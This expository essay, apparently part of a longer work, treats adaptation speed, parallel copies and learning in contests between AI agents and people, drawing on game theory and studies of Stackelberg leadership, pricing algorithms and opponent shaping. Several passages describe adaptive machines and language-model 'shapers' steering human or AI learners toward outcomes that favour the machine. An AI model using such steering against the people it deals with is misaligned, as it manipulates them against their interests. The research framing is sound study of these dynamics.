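Measurements of actual AI teams also show large differences between tasks. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* gives results from 2026 on how long teams of various sizes took to finish the same work. Tasks with independent parts gained the most from extra agents, and tasks whose steps depended on one another gained almost nothing. Amdahl's law held as an upper bound. For example, if 90% of a job can be divided, it allows 1,000 workers to finish it

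1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 1,000) = 9.9

times as fast. The teams stayed well below their bounds even on the most divisible tasks, so much of the loss came from something other than the order of the steps, such as coordination.

### Many opponents, and how alike they are

To collect more samples, copies need more opponents or more points of contact with the same one. For example, if a company's 200 branches all follow one pricing policy, 200 copies can each observe a different branch at the same time.

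What a copy learns from one opponent helps the others only if their opponents behave similarly. Suppose 1,000 copies play the guessing game against 1,000 people, each of whom favours one side 60% of the time. As calculated earlier, a copy that has to find its opponent's favoured side alone loses 5 on average. How much pooling reduces this depends on the people:

- If everyone favours heads, about 600 of the 1,000 choose heads in the first round. Chance alone would almost never produce such a large majority, so every copy knows what to guess from the second round on. The average loss is only 0.2.
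- If nine in ten favour heads, about 580 choose heads in the first round. The copies learn that most people favour heads, but each still has to find out whether its own opponent is an exception. The average loss is a little over 2.
- If half favour heads and half favour tails, about 500 choose heads. The total is no help in deciding what to guess against any particular person, and the average loss remains 5.

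In the evenly divided case, a simple merged update would do harm. The copies facing people who favour heads would push the shared weights one way, and the rest would push them the other way. The average update would be close to zero, even though every copy had collected good evidence about its own opponent. To use that evidence, the copies would have to keep a separate record for each person.

Differences between opponents also make it harder to find the best option. *Parallel Best Arm Identification in Heterogeneous Environments* (2022) proves that copies in different environments face a harder problem than copies in identical ones, even when they are only looking for the option that is best on average. That option may also suit few of the opponents. If half of a group of customers respond well to a firm opening offer and half to a soft one, a compromise might have the best average result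 without being the best choice for any of them.

How alike people are depends on the task. Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary on a model of one group, and it also worked on new people, so people evidently shared enough habits in that task for pooled data to be useful. A negotiator's bargaining limits or a trader's current holdings vary more from person to person, so a copy would have to learn them separately for each one.

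Copies of an AI are usually far more alike than people are, which can help their opponents. If the copies have the same weights and instructions, they share the same weaknesses. A thousand people who each play one round against a copy and then compare notes have a thousand samples of the same opponent.

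## How speed of adaptation decides who leads and who follows

So far, the faster learner has mostly faced opponents that do not adapt. When both sides adapt, the outcome also depends on their update frequencies, meaning how often each revises its behaviour. A party that updates much more often than its opponent can settle into its best response before the opponent changes its behaviour. The slower party then effectively moves first, which in some games gives it the better result.

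### How a slow firm comes to lead

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. Each firm chooses how many units to sell, and the price depends on the total:

price = 12 − q1 − q2

If firm 2 sells q2 units, firm 1's best response is to sell (12 − q2) ÷ 2, and the same rule holds for firm 2. At the Nash equilibrium each firm sells 4 units at a price of 4 and earns 16.

Now suppose firm 1 revises its quantity once a month, while firm 2 revises every evening by moving halfway from its current quantity to its best response. At the start of a month, firm 1 raises its quantity from 4 to 6, so firm 2's best response falls from 4 to 3.

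| Day | Firm 2 sells | Price | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 15 | 8.75 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 2.75 | 16.5 | 8.94 |
| 4 | 3.125 | 2.875 | 17.25 | 8.98 |
| 10 | 3.002 | 2.998 | 17.99 | 9.00 |

By the second week the firms have nearly reached the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader earns 18 and the follower 9. Firm 2 now earns little more than half of what it earned before, even though it computes its best response correctly every day.

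At first, firm 1 earns less than the 16 a day it gave up. It makes up the loss by the sixth day and averages 17.6 a day over a 30-day month. If it had reviewed its decision after three days, it would have seen an average of 14.5 and might well have gone back to selling 4. The long interval between its updates lets it see firm 2's full reaction.

A slow party gets the benefit of leading only if it judges each action by the results after the other side has reacted. Suppose firm 1 instead makes a best response each month to what firm 2 is selling at the time. It would go from 6 units to 4.5, then to about 4.1, and end up near 4 again, earning 16 instead of the leader's profit.

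### Games in which it is better to follow

If the firms choose prices instead of quantities, the follower does better than the leader. Suppose that each firm's sales are

12 − 2 × own price + rival's price

A firm's best response is to charge a quarter of (12 + its rival's price). At the Nash equilibrium, both firms charge 4, sell 8 units and earn 32. A leader would charge 4.29, because it knows that the follower will raise its own price to 4.07 in response. The leader earns 32.1. The follower earns 33.2, because it benefits from the leader's higher price and also undercuts it.

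In the game where firms choose quantities, a firm sells less when its rival sells more, so a leader can reduce the follower's sales by expanding its own. In the game where they choose prices, a firm charges more when its rival does, so the follower responds to a leader's price increase by raising its own price. Economists call the prices in this second game strategic complements.

In the guessing game, following is best of all. If the human could change sides only once a week, the AI would learn the human's side after one round and win the week's other 69 rounds. The human could prevent this by committing to toss a coin every round.

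| Game | Payoff when neither side leads | Slower party, as leader | Faster party, as follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing quantities | 16 | 18 | 9 |
| Choosing prices | 32 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Guessing game, human holds one side | 0 | −1 | 1 |

### The general result

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) proves that how often each side updates, relative to the other, can decide which side leads. One side is an organisation that makes decisions with a predictive model, and the other is the people who adapt their behaviour to it. For example, a bank may lend according to credit scores, and applicants may open extra credit cards to raise their scores. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that people respond immediately, which makes the organisation the leader.

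Zrnic and colleagues drop this assumption and divide time into epochs. In each epoch, the slower party updates once, and then the faster party updates a fixed number of times. The people update at a given rate, and the organisation chooses to update either more slowly than they do (termed "proactive") or faster ("reactive").

If an email company left its spam filter unchanged for months, spammers would write whatever gets past it. The company could instead retrain the filter every couple of hours while spammers change their emails once a week. A spammer's success would then depend mostly on how the filter reacts to the new emails, so a clever spammer would anticipate that reaction when writing them.

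The main theorem states that play approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium led by the organisation if the organisation is proactive, and the one led by the people if it is reactive. It requires the faster party to get close to its best response within each epoch, and the slower party's average regret to shrink towards zero. When the people are slower, this regret accounts for the organisation's reaction. The same condition separated the month-long planner from the naive firm above.

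People sometimes lead an algorithm in this way. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of ride-sharing in which drivers agreed to go offline together. The platform's pricing algorithm treated this as a shortage of drivers and raised fares, and the drivers then came back online to earn the higher fares. The plan worked because the algorithm reacted quickly.

The theorem also assumes that one side updates far more often than the other. Strictly, the number of fast updates per epoch has to grow without limit, but in practice a modest number may be enough. For example, a party that closes half the remaining gap with each update has closed 99.9% of it after ten. In a related result, the paper shows that a fixed number of updates can be enough when people improve their behaviour by steady steps and begin each epoch where they left off. If they began each epoch from an arbitrary point, the same error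 would keep coming back. The theorem doesn't determine who leads when the two sides update at similar rates.

A slow leader also has few samples to learn from, because it sees the full consequences of only one action per epoch. In the paper's method, the leader changes its action slightly at random in each epoch, observes its loss after the follower has reacted, and adjusts. The upper bound on its average excess loss falls with the fourth root of the number of epochs, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many epochs. The paper's simulations ran for 50,000 epochs, which would take 137 years at one epoch a day. A human who leads a faster AI would need to predict the AI's reactions by reasoning or from prior knowledge, because finding the best action by trial and error would take too long.

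The parties may also compete over their speeds. Zrnic and colleagues point out that if both want to lead, each may keep slowing down until they hardly interact. In the quantity game, two firms that both insisted on selling 6 units would drive the price to zero. Deliberately changing pace can therefore matter as much as how fast each side can adapt.

### When both sides want the slower one to lead

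In a zero-sum game, where one side gains what the other loses, following is never worse than leading, so an organisation with far more computing power than the people it deals with has no reason to want the lead. Zrnic and colleagues show that such an organisation can also prefer to follow in games where both sides can gain, and that the people may prefer to lead.

Suppose a bank predicts how well applicants will repay by multiplying their credit scores by a weight. Scores are measured relative to the average, and the right weight for uninflated scores is 1. Applicants can inflate their scores by up to 2 units.

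If the bank leads, it sets the weight and keeps it fixed. Any positive weight rewards higher scores, so every applicant adds the full 2 units. The bank expects this and does best with a weight of 0.2. Inflation then raises each applicant's prediction by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

If the applicants lead, the bank adjusts its weight to whatever they do. Its best weight is

1 ÷ (1 + inflation²)

Adding 2 units would again bring the weight down to 0.2 and gain the applicants 0.4. Adding only 1 unit leaves the weight at 0.5 and gains them 0.5, so they choose that. The bank also gains, because its avoidable loss, measured as half the average squared error, falls from 0.4 to 0.25. The applicants restrain themselves because the bank reacts quickly to exaggeration. If they could never add more than 1 unit, it would make no difference who led.

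A real bank could do better than this one by subtracting the inflation that all applicants share, which the simple formula doesn't allow. But the paper proves a similar result for logistic regression, a method for sorting cases into two groups, when only people in the less favoured group inflate their scores. Both sides do at least as well if the people lead, and sometimes better.

A bigger problem is that the model treats all the applicants as a single player. One applicant out of a million barely affects the bank's weight, so they gain by adding the full 2 units whatever the others do. The applicants can lead only if they coordinate, as the drivers did. Copies of one AI agent might coordinate more easily than a million strangers.

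### People against a program with adjustable speed

Real opponents often differ in speed by less than the theorem requires. In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a range of speeds on people recruited online. Participants tried to keep a circle on the screen as small as possible by moving a mouse cursor. The circle's size showed the participant's cost, which depended on the cursor's position and on a hidden action by the AI.

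The AI had its own cost function, and at each update it moved some fraction of the way to its best response. The researchers set this fraction, the adaptation rate, at 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1. At 0 the AI stayed at its Nash action, and at 1 it went straight to its best response. If it updated 60 times a second, as often as the researchers recorded data, it would close half the gap in about 12 seconds at a rate of 0.001, just over one second at 0.01 and a tenth of a second at 0.1.

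Each trial lasted 25 seconds, and the researchers analyzed the last five. They tested three versions of the game, with 30 participants in each. In the version where both sides had two controls, people ended near the Nash equilibrium at an adaptation rate of 0.001 and near the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium at 0.1. At 0.01, they ended about halfway between the two.

With a slow AI, moving the cursor showed participants what would happen if the AI stayed where it was. But a fast AI had already reacted by the time they judged the circle's size, so the size reflected that reaction. They could then find the leader's best position by trying different places, without needing to know that they were leading.

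This lowered their costs. The game's formulas give the human a cost of about 0.21 at the Nash equilibrium and −0.07 at the human-led one. Isa and colleagues describe the AI's cost as relatively constant, but their detailed results show a U shape, with a cost near zero at the middle rate. Both descriptions fit the game's design, because the two equilibria lie on opposite sides of the AI's ideal outcome and at equal distances from it. The AI's cost is therefore about 0.91 at each equilibrium and much lower in between. In a game like the quantity example, a faster AI would have made the human better off and itself worse off.

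The researchers also simulated the experiment. A simulated human who only followed the slope of the current cost would have ended up at the same point whatever the AI's speed. When the simulated human instead tried small movements in opposite directions, gave the AI ten updates to react to each, and compared the costs, play shifted as it had with real people. People seem to have learned in a similar way.

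In a second experiment, another 30 people also saw a grid of 49 shaded dots around the cursor, which showed what their cost would be at nearby positions if the AI kept its current action. Faster adaptation still moved play towards the human-led equilibrium, but people generally ended up closer to the Nash equilibrium than those who saw only the circle. At the middle rate, their costs rose. The grid showed the costs at that moment correctly, but it steered people towards positions that stopped being good once the AI reacted.

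The sampling rate may explain part of this change, since it was 60 samples a second with the circle and 24 with the map. If the AI updated once per sample, it took 2.5 times as long to adapt in wall-clock time when people saw the map. Slower adaptation would also push play towards the Nash equilibrium.

### Online shops that reprice at different speeds

Retailers that set prices by computer face a similar contest over months or years. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected 3.6 million hourly prices for allergy drugs from five large US online retailers between April 2018 and October 2019. Two of the retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them early each morning, and two changed them once a week, just after midnight on Sunday.

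The fast retailers reacted to the slow ones. After one of the weekly retailers changed the price of a product, the two fastest changed their own prices for that product 13% and 34% more often than usual over the next three days. To rule out ordinary weekly patterns, Brown and MacKay compared these weeks with weeks when the weekly retailer left its price alone. They found no similar rise before the change, which might have appeared if all the retailers were responding to the same news.

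The retailers' prices for identical products also followed the order the price game predicts. The daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30% more. This is weaker evidence about speed, because the retailers may differ in their costs or in how carefully their customers compare prices. The gaps are also larger than in the price game above, where the follower charges only 5% less than the leader.

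Brown and MacKay explain the pattern with a model in which a slow retailer can't change its price until its next scheduled update. It knows that a faster rival will slightly undercut any price it sets, so it has less reason to start with a low one. Even without colluding, both firms charge more than they would if they set prices at the same moment, and the faster one earns more. In the model fitted to their data, the differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and left consumers 4% worse off.

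In the model, firms that can choose how often to change their prices end up choosing different frequencies, because each earns more by differing from its rival than by matching it. In the price game, if the rival reprices every week, a firm earns 33.2 by repricing every hour and 32 by also repricing every week. If the rival reprices every hour, the firm earns 32.1 by repricing every week and 32 by also repricing every hour. The faster firm earns more, so each would prefer to be the faster one.

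Fast repricing is cheap. In a letter to the UK's competition authority, MacKay and Brown describe a service that reacts to competitors' price changes within 90 seconds for $249 a month, or hourly for $79.

If two firms set prices only by reacting to each other, prices can rise far too high. Brown and MacKay recall two booksellers on Amazon offering the same book. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each full cycle raised both prices by about 27%, until the book cost nearly $24 million. From a starting price of $100, that would take about 52 cycles.

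### The Red King effect

Biologists have studied the same question in species that evolve at different rates. Under the Red Queen hypothesis, faster evolution is an advantage. For example, a parasite that evolves faster than its host can keep overcoming the host's defences. But *The Red King Effect* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2003) found that when two species cooperate, the one that evolves more slowly may do better.

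Ants, for example, protect some caterpillars and receive food from them. Each species can be generous, giving a lot and taking little, or selfish. As Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, set out the model, the payoffs are:

| | Fast species generous | Fast species selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Slow species generous | k to each | 1 to slow, 2 to fast |
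| Slow species selfish | 2 to slow, 1 to fast | 0 to each |

In this simple model, evolution ends with one species selfish and the other generous, and neither can then gain by changing. Either species could end up with the payoff of 2.

*Evolving slower gets you the bigger piece of the pie* (Max Planck Society, 2003) describes how the relative speed of evolution affects which of two species gets the larger share. If both species are mostly selfish, both would gain by becoming generous. The faster species changes first, and the slower one can then stay selfish. If both are mostly generous, the faster species becomes selfish first and gets the larger share.

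If one species evolves far faster than the other, the result depends only on how the slow one behaves at the start. The fast species becomes generous if the selfish share of the slow species is above

(2 − k) ÷ (3 − k)

When k is 1.5, this threshold is one third, so the slow species gets the 2 in two thirds of cases if every starting share is equally likely. When k is 0.5, the threshold is 60% and the slow species gets the 2 in only 40% of cases. Slow evolution is therefore an advantage in this basic model only when k is above 1, which means each species gets more from mutual generosity than from being generous to a selfish partner.

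Bergstrom and Lachmann found that population structure adds to the slow species' advantage. According to the Max Planck account, each species grows best in places where it is selfish and its partner is generous, so most individuals come from such places. When members of the two species meet, both therefore tend to be selfish, and in that situation the faster species gives way.

A firm with these payoffs could lead on purpose by committing to being selfish, and collect 2 every time. A species can't plan, so it benefits from being slow only if it happens to start out selfish enough. Lachmann compares the effect to a known result in bargaining, where a negotiator may do better with "one's hands tied".

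The advantage may also be temporary. Veller and colleagues added chance events and rare mutations to the model, and these occasionally moved the two species from one arrangement to the other. Over a long enough time, neither the starting point nor the length of a generation affected which species did better. The strength of natural selection still mattered, but its long-run effect was often the opposite of its short-run effect. In contests where one side's gain was the other's loss, as in the guessing game, evolving faster remained an advantage.

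Whether faster or slower evolution wins between cooperating species also depends on the number of participants and their payoffs. *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2013) found that faster evolution can win when each interaction involves more than two individuals, even if slower evolution would win between pairs. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) found that rewards for cooperation, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can also change which species benefits.

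## Learning how the other side learns

An agent that can predict an opponent's next move may not know how the opponent will react to the agent's behaviour. In the guessing game, an AI that always guesses the side the human favours earns 0.2 a round until the human notices and stops favouring it. If the AI guessed that side in only three rounds out of four, it would earn 0.1 a round, but the human might take longer to notice. The AI can't tell which approach would earn more overall without knowing how the human responds to each.

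Learning how the human responds to a policy takes far more samples than learning what the human chooses. Every round reveals one of the human's choices, but the AI sees the response to a policy only after following it long enough for the human to react. If that takes a week, the AI gets 70 samples of the human's choices and only one of the response to its policy. Comparing ten policies would take at least ten weeks.

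### Three ways for a machine to adapt to people

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested both kinds of learning in three experiments, each with 20 people recruited online. Participants moved a cursor left or right to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar showed the participant's cost, which depended on the cursor's position, h, and on a number m that the machine chose and the participant couldn't see. The machine's own cost was

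½m² + h² − hm

This is lowest when h and m are both 0. For any given h, the machine's best response is m = h. The game's formulas give these costs for the outcomes that matter here:

| Outcome | h | m | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Limit of the second experiment | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
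| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting m in the direction that lowered its own cost. Each person played 14 trials of 40 seconds, two at each of the machine's seven adaptation rates. At the slowest rate, m stayed at −0.2, and people ended near the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest rate, m matched h immediately, and people ended near the outcome in which the human leads. Isa and colleagues later found the same pattern in a similar game.

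Chasnov and colleagues point out that this would not have happened if people had also adapted by gradient descent. People would then have ended at the Nash equilibrium however fast the machine adapted, like the simulated human in Isa and colleagues' study who followed only the slope of the current cost.

In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people responded to it. It followed a rule of the form m = slope × h for a 20-second trial, then added a constant to m for another trial and compared the median positions:

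estimated response = change in h ÷ change in m

An estimate of −0.2 means that people moved the cursor 0.2 to the left for each unit the machine added to m. The machine then chose the slope that would be best if people kept responding to m this way, and repeated the process with a new pair of trials.

The estimates agreed with theory, but using them made the machine worse off, because it had learned how people respond to m but not how they respond to its rule for choosing m. A response of −0.2 suggested that a higher m would push h down towards 0, the machine's target, so the best slope seemed to be 1.17 instead of 1. But a steeper slope also gave people more m for each step to the right, and because a higher m shortened their bar, they moved further right. Over ten pairs of trials, the policies shifted significantly towards the limit in the table, although the shift in positions was not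 statistically significant.

### Steering people by comparing whole trials

The third experiment measured the response to the rule directly. The machine again set m to L × h, where L is the slope, and worked as follows:

1. It used slope L for one 20-second trial and a slightly different slope, L + Δ, for the next.
2. It calculated its own cost in each trial from the median positions.
3. It divided the difference in cost by Δ, which gave an estimate of how fast its cost rose with the slope.
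4. It subtracted twice that estimate from L and began a new pair of trials.

The machine started at a slope of 1, where the human leads. The formulas show where a person who minimises the bar will end up at various slopes:

| Slope | h | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| 0.8 | 0.132 | 0.089 | 0.009 |
| 0.6 | 0.056 | 0.095 | 0.002 |
| 5/11 (about 0.45) | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

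At a slope of 5/11, the person's cost is about 0.096 + 0.4h², so moving the cursor either way from the centre makes the bar taller. People therefore do best at the centre, which is also the best position for the machine. They are worse off there than when they lead, but better off than at the Nash equilibrium.

Over ten pairs of trials, people moved from the human-led outcome to the machine's optimum. The slope had not quite reached 5/11 by the end, but the machine's cost was not significantly above its minimum. People responded optimally to the bar they saw, while the machine only observed which slopes lowered its cost and never estimated what people wanted.

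This learning used a lot of data. The software recorded 60 readings a second, and in the first experiment the machine could react to each one. In the third, the machine reduced the 1,200 readings from each trial to a single cost value, and it needed two trials to estimate the slope's effect once. In nearly seven minutes of play, it used 24,000 readings to adjust one number ten times. With a hundred adjustable numbers, the same method would need 101 trials for each adjustment. A faster computer wouldn't have shortened the trials, because people needed time to find a new position.

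A person who knew the method could have resisted it by moving the cursor further from the centre whenever the slope fell. This could have made low slopes look worse, so that the machine raised the slope again. The person would have had to accept a taller bar for a few trials. Chasnov and colleagues note that the machine could in turn learn to anticipate such reasoning, and so on without end, but they didn't see this happen. Their participants could not see m and were told only to keep the bar small.

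### Leading a predictable learner

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) work out how much a player, here called the planner, can gain by planning against an opponent that learns in a known way. The planner knows both sides' payoffs. The opponent is a no-regret learner, meaning that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on.

Under mild conditions, the planner can always get nearly the payoff of a Stackelberg leader. It repeats the leader's action, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly the best one for the learner. A learner that kept replying differently would build up regret. In some games the planner can get much more, as in this example, adapted from the paper. Each cell gives the planner's payoff, then the learner's.

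| | Learner: Left | Learner: Middle | Learner: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner: Top | 0, 0.02 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Planner: Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

A planner that commits to a fixed mixture of Top and Bottom can earn at most 0 a round. A planner that switches actions partway through can earn more if the learner always chooses the action that would have earned the most so far. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the planner plays Top for the first 500, so the learner settles on Left and the planner earns almost nothing. Then the planner switches to Bottom. After about ten rounds, Left's total has fallen below 0, and Middle's is still far below 0 because of the first 500 rounds. Right's total is 0, so the learner chooses Right until the end, and the planner earns 2 in each of about 490 rounds.

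The trick works against any "mean-based" learner, which rarely chooses an action whose total past payoff is well below another's. Several widely used no-regret methods are mean-based. The learner in the example ends with almost no regret, because it earned about 0 and no fixed action would have earned more. But Middle would have earned it 1 in each of the 490 rounds when it chose Right.

A stricter measure, swap regret, counts that loss. For each action, it compares the learner's payoff in the rounds when it used that action with what the best replacement would have earned in those rounds. Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, a planner can't average more than the leader's payoff against a learner with low swap regret. The same limit holds if the learner has only two actions, or if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

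The guessing game meets both of the last two conditions, so a no-regret AI can't keep losing a fixed amount per round, but it can still lose something. Suppose the AI starts at even odds and leans slightly towards whichever side the human has chosen more often. After one heads, it guesses heads 50.5% of the time. The human, who knows the rule, then chooses tails, which earns 0.01 on average and returns the AI to even odds. Over 10,000 rounds of alternating heads and tails, the human earns 50 on average.

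An AI that reacted ten times as strongly would lose about 500. But it would also learn faster when a human favours one side 60% of the time, reaching a 90% chance of guessing that side in about 55 rounds instead of 550. Faster adaptation makes this kind of learner better against a human with a fixed habit and worse against one who anticipates the adaptation. An AI that also tracked the order of the choices would soon detect the alternation and win nearly every round.

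Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, compare this game to a penalty kick against a goalkeeper who leans towards the side that past kicks have favoured. They find that, under certain conditions, errors in the goalkeeper's records don't protect him, and the kicker's total gain can still grow with the square root of the number of kicks. It can't grow in proportion to the number of kicks, because every unit she gains adds to the goalkeeper's regret.

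### What the planner has to know

A planner that knows the learner's rule may still be unable to find the best plan in practice. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that in games where both sides can gain, no efficient method can always come within a small fixed amount per round of the best plan against a mean-based learner, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. But in zero-sum games, the planner gets close to the maximum by playing a best response to the learner's current behaviour in each round.

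The difficulty arises in the worst case for games whose number of actions grows with their length. It gives a learner little protection in a game as small as the one above, where the plan has two steps. But in a large contest, extra computation could help a planner find better ways to lead the other side.

The planner also needs to know the learner's payoffs, and computation can't always reveal them. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) constructs two games that are identical for the planner but have different payoffs for the learner. Whatever method the planner uses, some no-regret learner can behave in a way that doesn't show which game it is playing and keeps the planner well below the leader's payoff in one of them. In some cases where the planner knows more about how the learner updates, it can spend an initial period inferring the learner's payoffs from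 its reactions, then act as leader for the rest of the game.

### Shaping an opponent by trial and error

An agent can also learn to steer another learner without knowing its learning rule or payoffs, if it can practise for long enough. Researchers call such steering opponent shaping. LOLA, an early method from 2018, required the agent to know its opponent's learning rule and calculate how its own actions would affect the opponent's next update. In later methods, the agent treats the opponent's whole learning process as the environment and learns by trial and error which behaviour earns more reward over many updates.

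Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, applied this to a small language model from 2024. Two copies of the model played simple games in blocks of 20 rounds. One was an ordinary learner, which adjusted its weights after every block to earn more. The other, the shaper, updated only after its opponent had done so five times, and aimed to maximise its total payoff over the whole sequence. The resulting average payoffs per round were:

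| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Two ordinary learners ended up betraying each other. The shaper reduced its cooperation early in training, held it for a while at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. An ordinary learner given a summary of past rounds, as the shaper was, did not achieve this result.

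In matching pennies, which is the same as the guessing game, the opponent lost almost every round. The winning outcomes were split evenly between heads and tails, so the opponent could have broken even against the same choices by always playing one side. A no-regret learner would not have kept losing like this. The result shows that a common training method for language models doesn't provide the protection that no-regret learners have in theory. In Stag Hunt, where two players do best by hunting together, the shaper led both sides to the better outcome.

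The experiment used one small model, games with two actions per player, and no conversation between the players. The shaper also needed a lot of practice. Each update used five parallel games of 100 rounds. If each of the 200 to 300 training cycles was one update, the shaper played at least 100,000 rounds. Playing that many against one person would take 27 years at ten rounds a day. To shape people, an agent would have to practise on a model of them, as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary did, or start with a good idea of how they learn.

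People may try to shape adaptive programs too. *A dynamic, embodied paradigm to investigate the role of serotonin in decision-making* reports that people playing Stag Hunt with a program took longer over their moves when it adapted to them than when it followed a fixed strategy. The researchers suggest that people might have been trying to guide the program towards hunting together, but slower moves alone are weak evidence of that.

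### Why a learner may want to react late

Each of these methods makes the learner draw the wrong conclusion from what it sees. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris et al., 2022) shows that a learner can remove the incentive to mislead it by waiting before it uses new information.

Suppose a shop sells the same customer one item per round. The item is worth 0.8 to the customer, but the shop doesn't know this and charges 0.6, so the customer gains 0.2 by buying. If one refusal would make the shop cut its price to 0.4 for good, the customer could give up that 0.2 now to save 0.2 in every later round. A shop that reacts at once therefore encourages the customer to pretend that the price is too high.

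How tempting this is depends on how much the customer cares about the future. Let γ be the weight that the customer gives each round relative to the one before it. This can reflect impatience or the chance that the relationship will end. If the shop reacts only after D rounds, the weights of all the rounds that today's choice can affect add up to

γ^D + γ^(D+1) + γ^(D+2) + … = γ^D ÷ (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and an immediate reaction (D = 1), the sum is 9. Refusing then loses 0.2 but brings future savings worth 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. With D = 22, the sum is 0.985 and the savings are worth 0.197, which is less than the 0.2 lost by refusing.

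The same sum gives a general limit. If payoffs in each round lie between 0 and 1, misleading the learner can't gain an opponent more than γ^D ÷ (1 − γ), so the opponent will never sacrifice more than that in a round. To keep the sacrifice below 0.05 when γ = 0.9, the learner needs

10 × 0.9^D ≤ 0.05

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 51, or about five days at ten rounds a day. For a more patient opponent, with γ = 0.99, D is 757, or about 76 days.

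The delay ensures only that each of the opponent's responses is within 0.05 of the best one. The opponent can still be slightly dishonest, so the learner needs a method that tolerates small errors. Haghtalab and colleagues develop such methods for setting prices and for dividing guards among targets, among other problems.

Waiting also increases the learner's regret. The simplest way to wait is to run D separate copies of a learning program and use them in turn, each learning only from its own rounds. With D = 51, this can multiply the learner's total regret by 51. Regret is often lower if the learner plans a batch of varied actions, observes all the responses, and then updates once. In several of the problems that Haghtalab and colleagues study, waiting then adds a roughly fixed amount to the regret, which matters less the longer the game lasts.

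The opponent also has to believe that the learner will wait. In the model, the learner commits to a method before play begins, and the opponent knows which one. An AI that could react within a second would need a way to show that it will wait, such as having a third party hold back the data until the delay has passed.

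## What the slower party gains by setting the pace

The slower party doesn't have to rely on a fast learner's willingness to wait, because it often decides when and how the two meet. It may control four things:

- the total number of rounds
- the time between rounds
- how often the other side may revise its behaviour
- how many channels are open at once

A channel is a separate line of play, such as a second game with the same person or a game with someone who has the same habits. One decision can change several of these at once. A person who replies once a day instead of ten times makes the gaps longer and, if the contest ends on a fixed date, also cuts the number of rounds. But each control has its own effect on the three kinds of speed:

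| What the slower party does | Sample efficiency | Serial speed | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays fewer rounds in total | Decides a larger share of a smaller total | Same steps per round, in fewer rounds | Fewer samples from each channel |
| Leaves more time between rounds | Saves more days for each round it saves | More steps per round | More time to prepare, but no more samples per round |
| Allows fewer revisions | Worth less, because early conclusions have to wait | Worth less, for the same reason | Can gather a whole batch of samples at once |
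| Opens fewer channels | Worth more, because samples are scarcer | No change | Surplus copies have nobody to play |

### The guessing game at different paces

The AI needs about 65 rounds to find the human's habit, which takes about 6.5 days at ten rounds a day and 65 days at one. The slower pace also gives the AI ten times as long to think per round. The ordinary agent then has 4.32 million serial steps per round and the agent that thinks a thousand times faster has 4.32 billion, but both still need about 65 days to find the habit.

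The human loses as much per round at the slower pace. The AI wins 195 on average over 1,000 rounds, which take 100 days at ten rounds a day and nearly three years at one a day.

Playing fewer rounds in total does reduce the AI's share. Over 20 rounds, an AI that always guesses the side that has come up more often so far wins about 1.7 on average, while one that knew the habit from the start would win 4. That is 43% of the possible winnings, compared with more than 97% over 1,000 rounds.

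A human who wants to keep playing can get the same protection by changing habits. Suppose the human tosses a coin after every 20 rounds to decide which side to favour next, and the AI knows when each toss happens. By the end of each 20 rounds, the AI can guess the favoured side correctly about 81% of the time, but after the next toss it has to start learning again.

| Human picks a new side | AI's best guess right at end of spell | AI wins per round |
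|---|---|---|
| Every 5 rounds | 68% | 0.04 |
| Every 20 rounds | 81% | 0.09 |
| Every 100 rounds | 98% | 0.15 |
| Never | approaches 100% | approaches 0.20 |

An AI that didn't know when the spells began would do worse.

Pace matters much more if habits change with the calendar. Suppose the human picks a new side every Monday. At ten rounds a day, the AI gets 70 rounds with each habit and wins about 9.8 a week. At one round a day, it gets seven rounds and wins about 0.34. Playing a tenth as often therefore cuts the human's weekly losses by a factor of more than 28.

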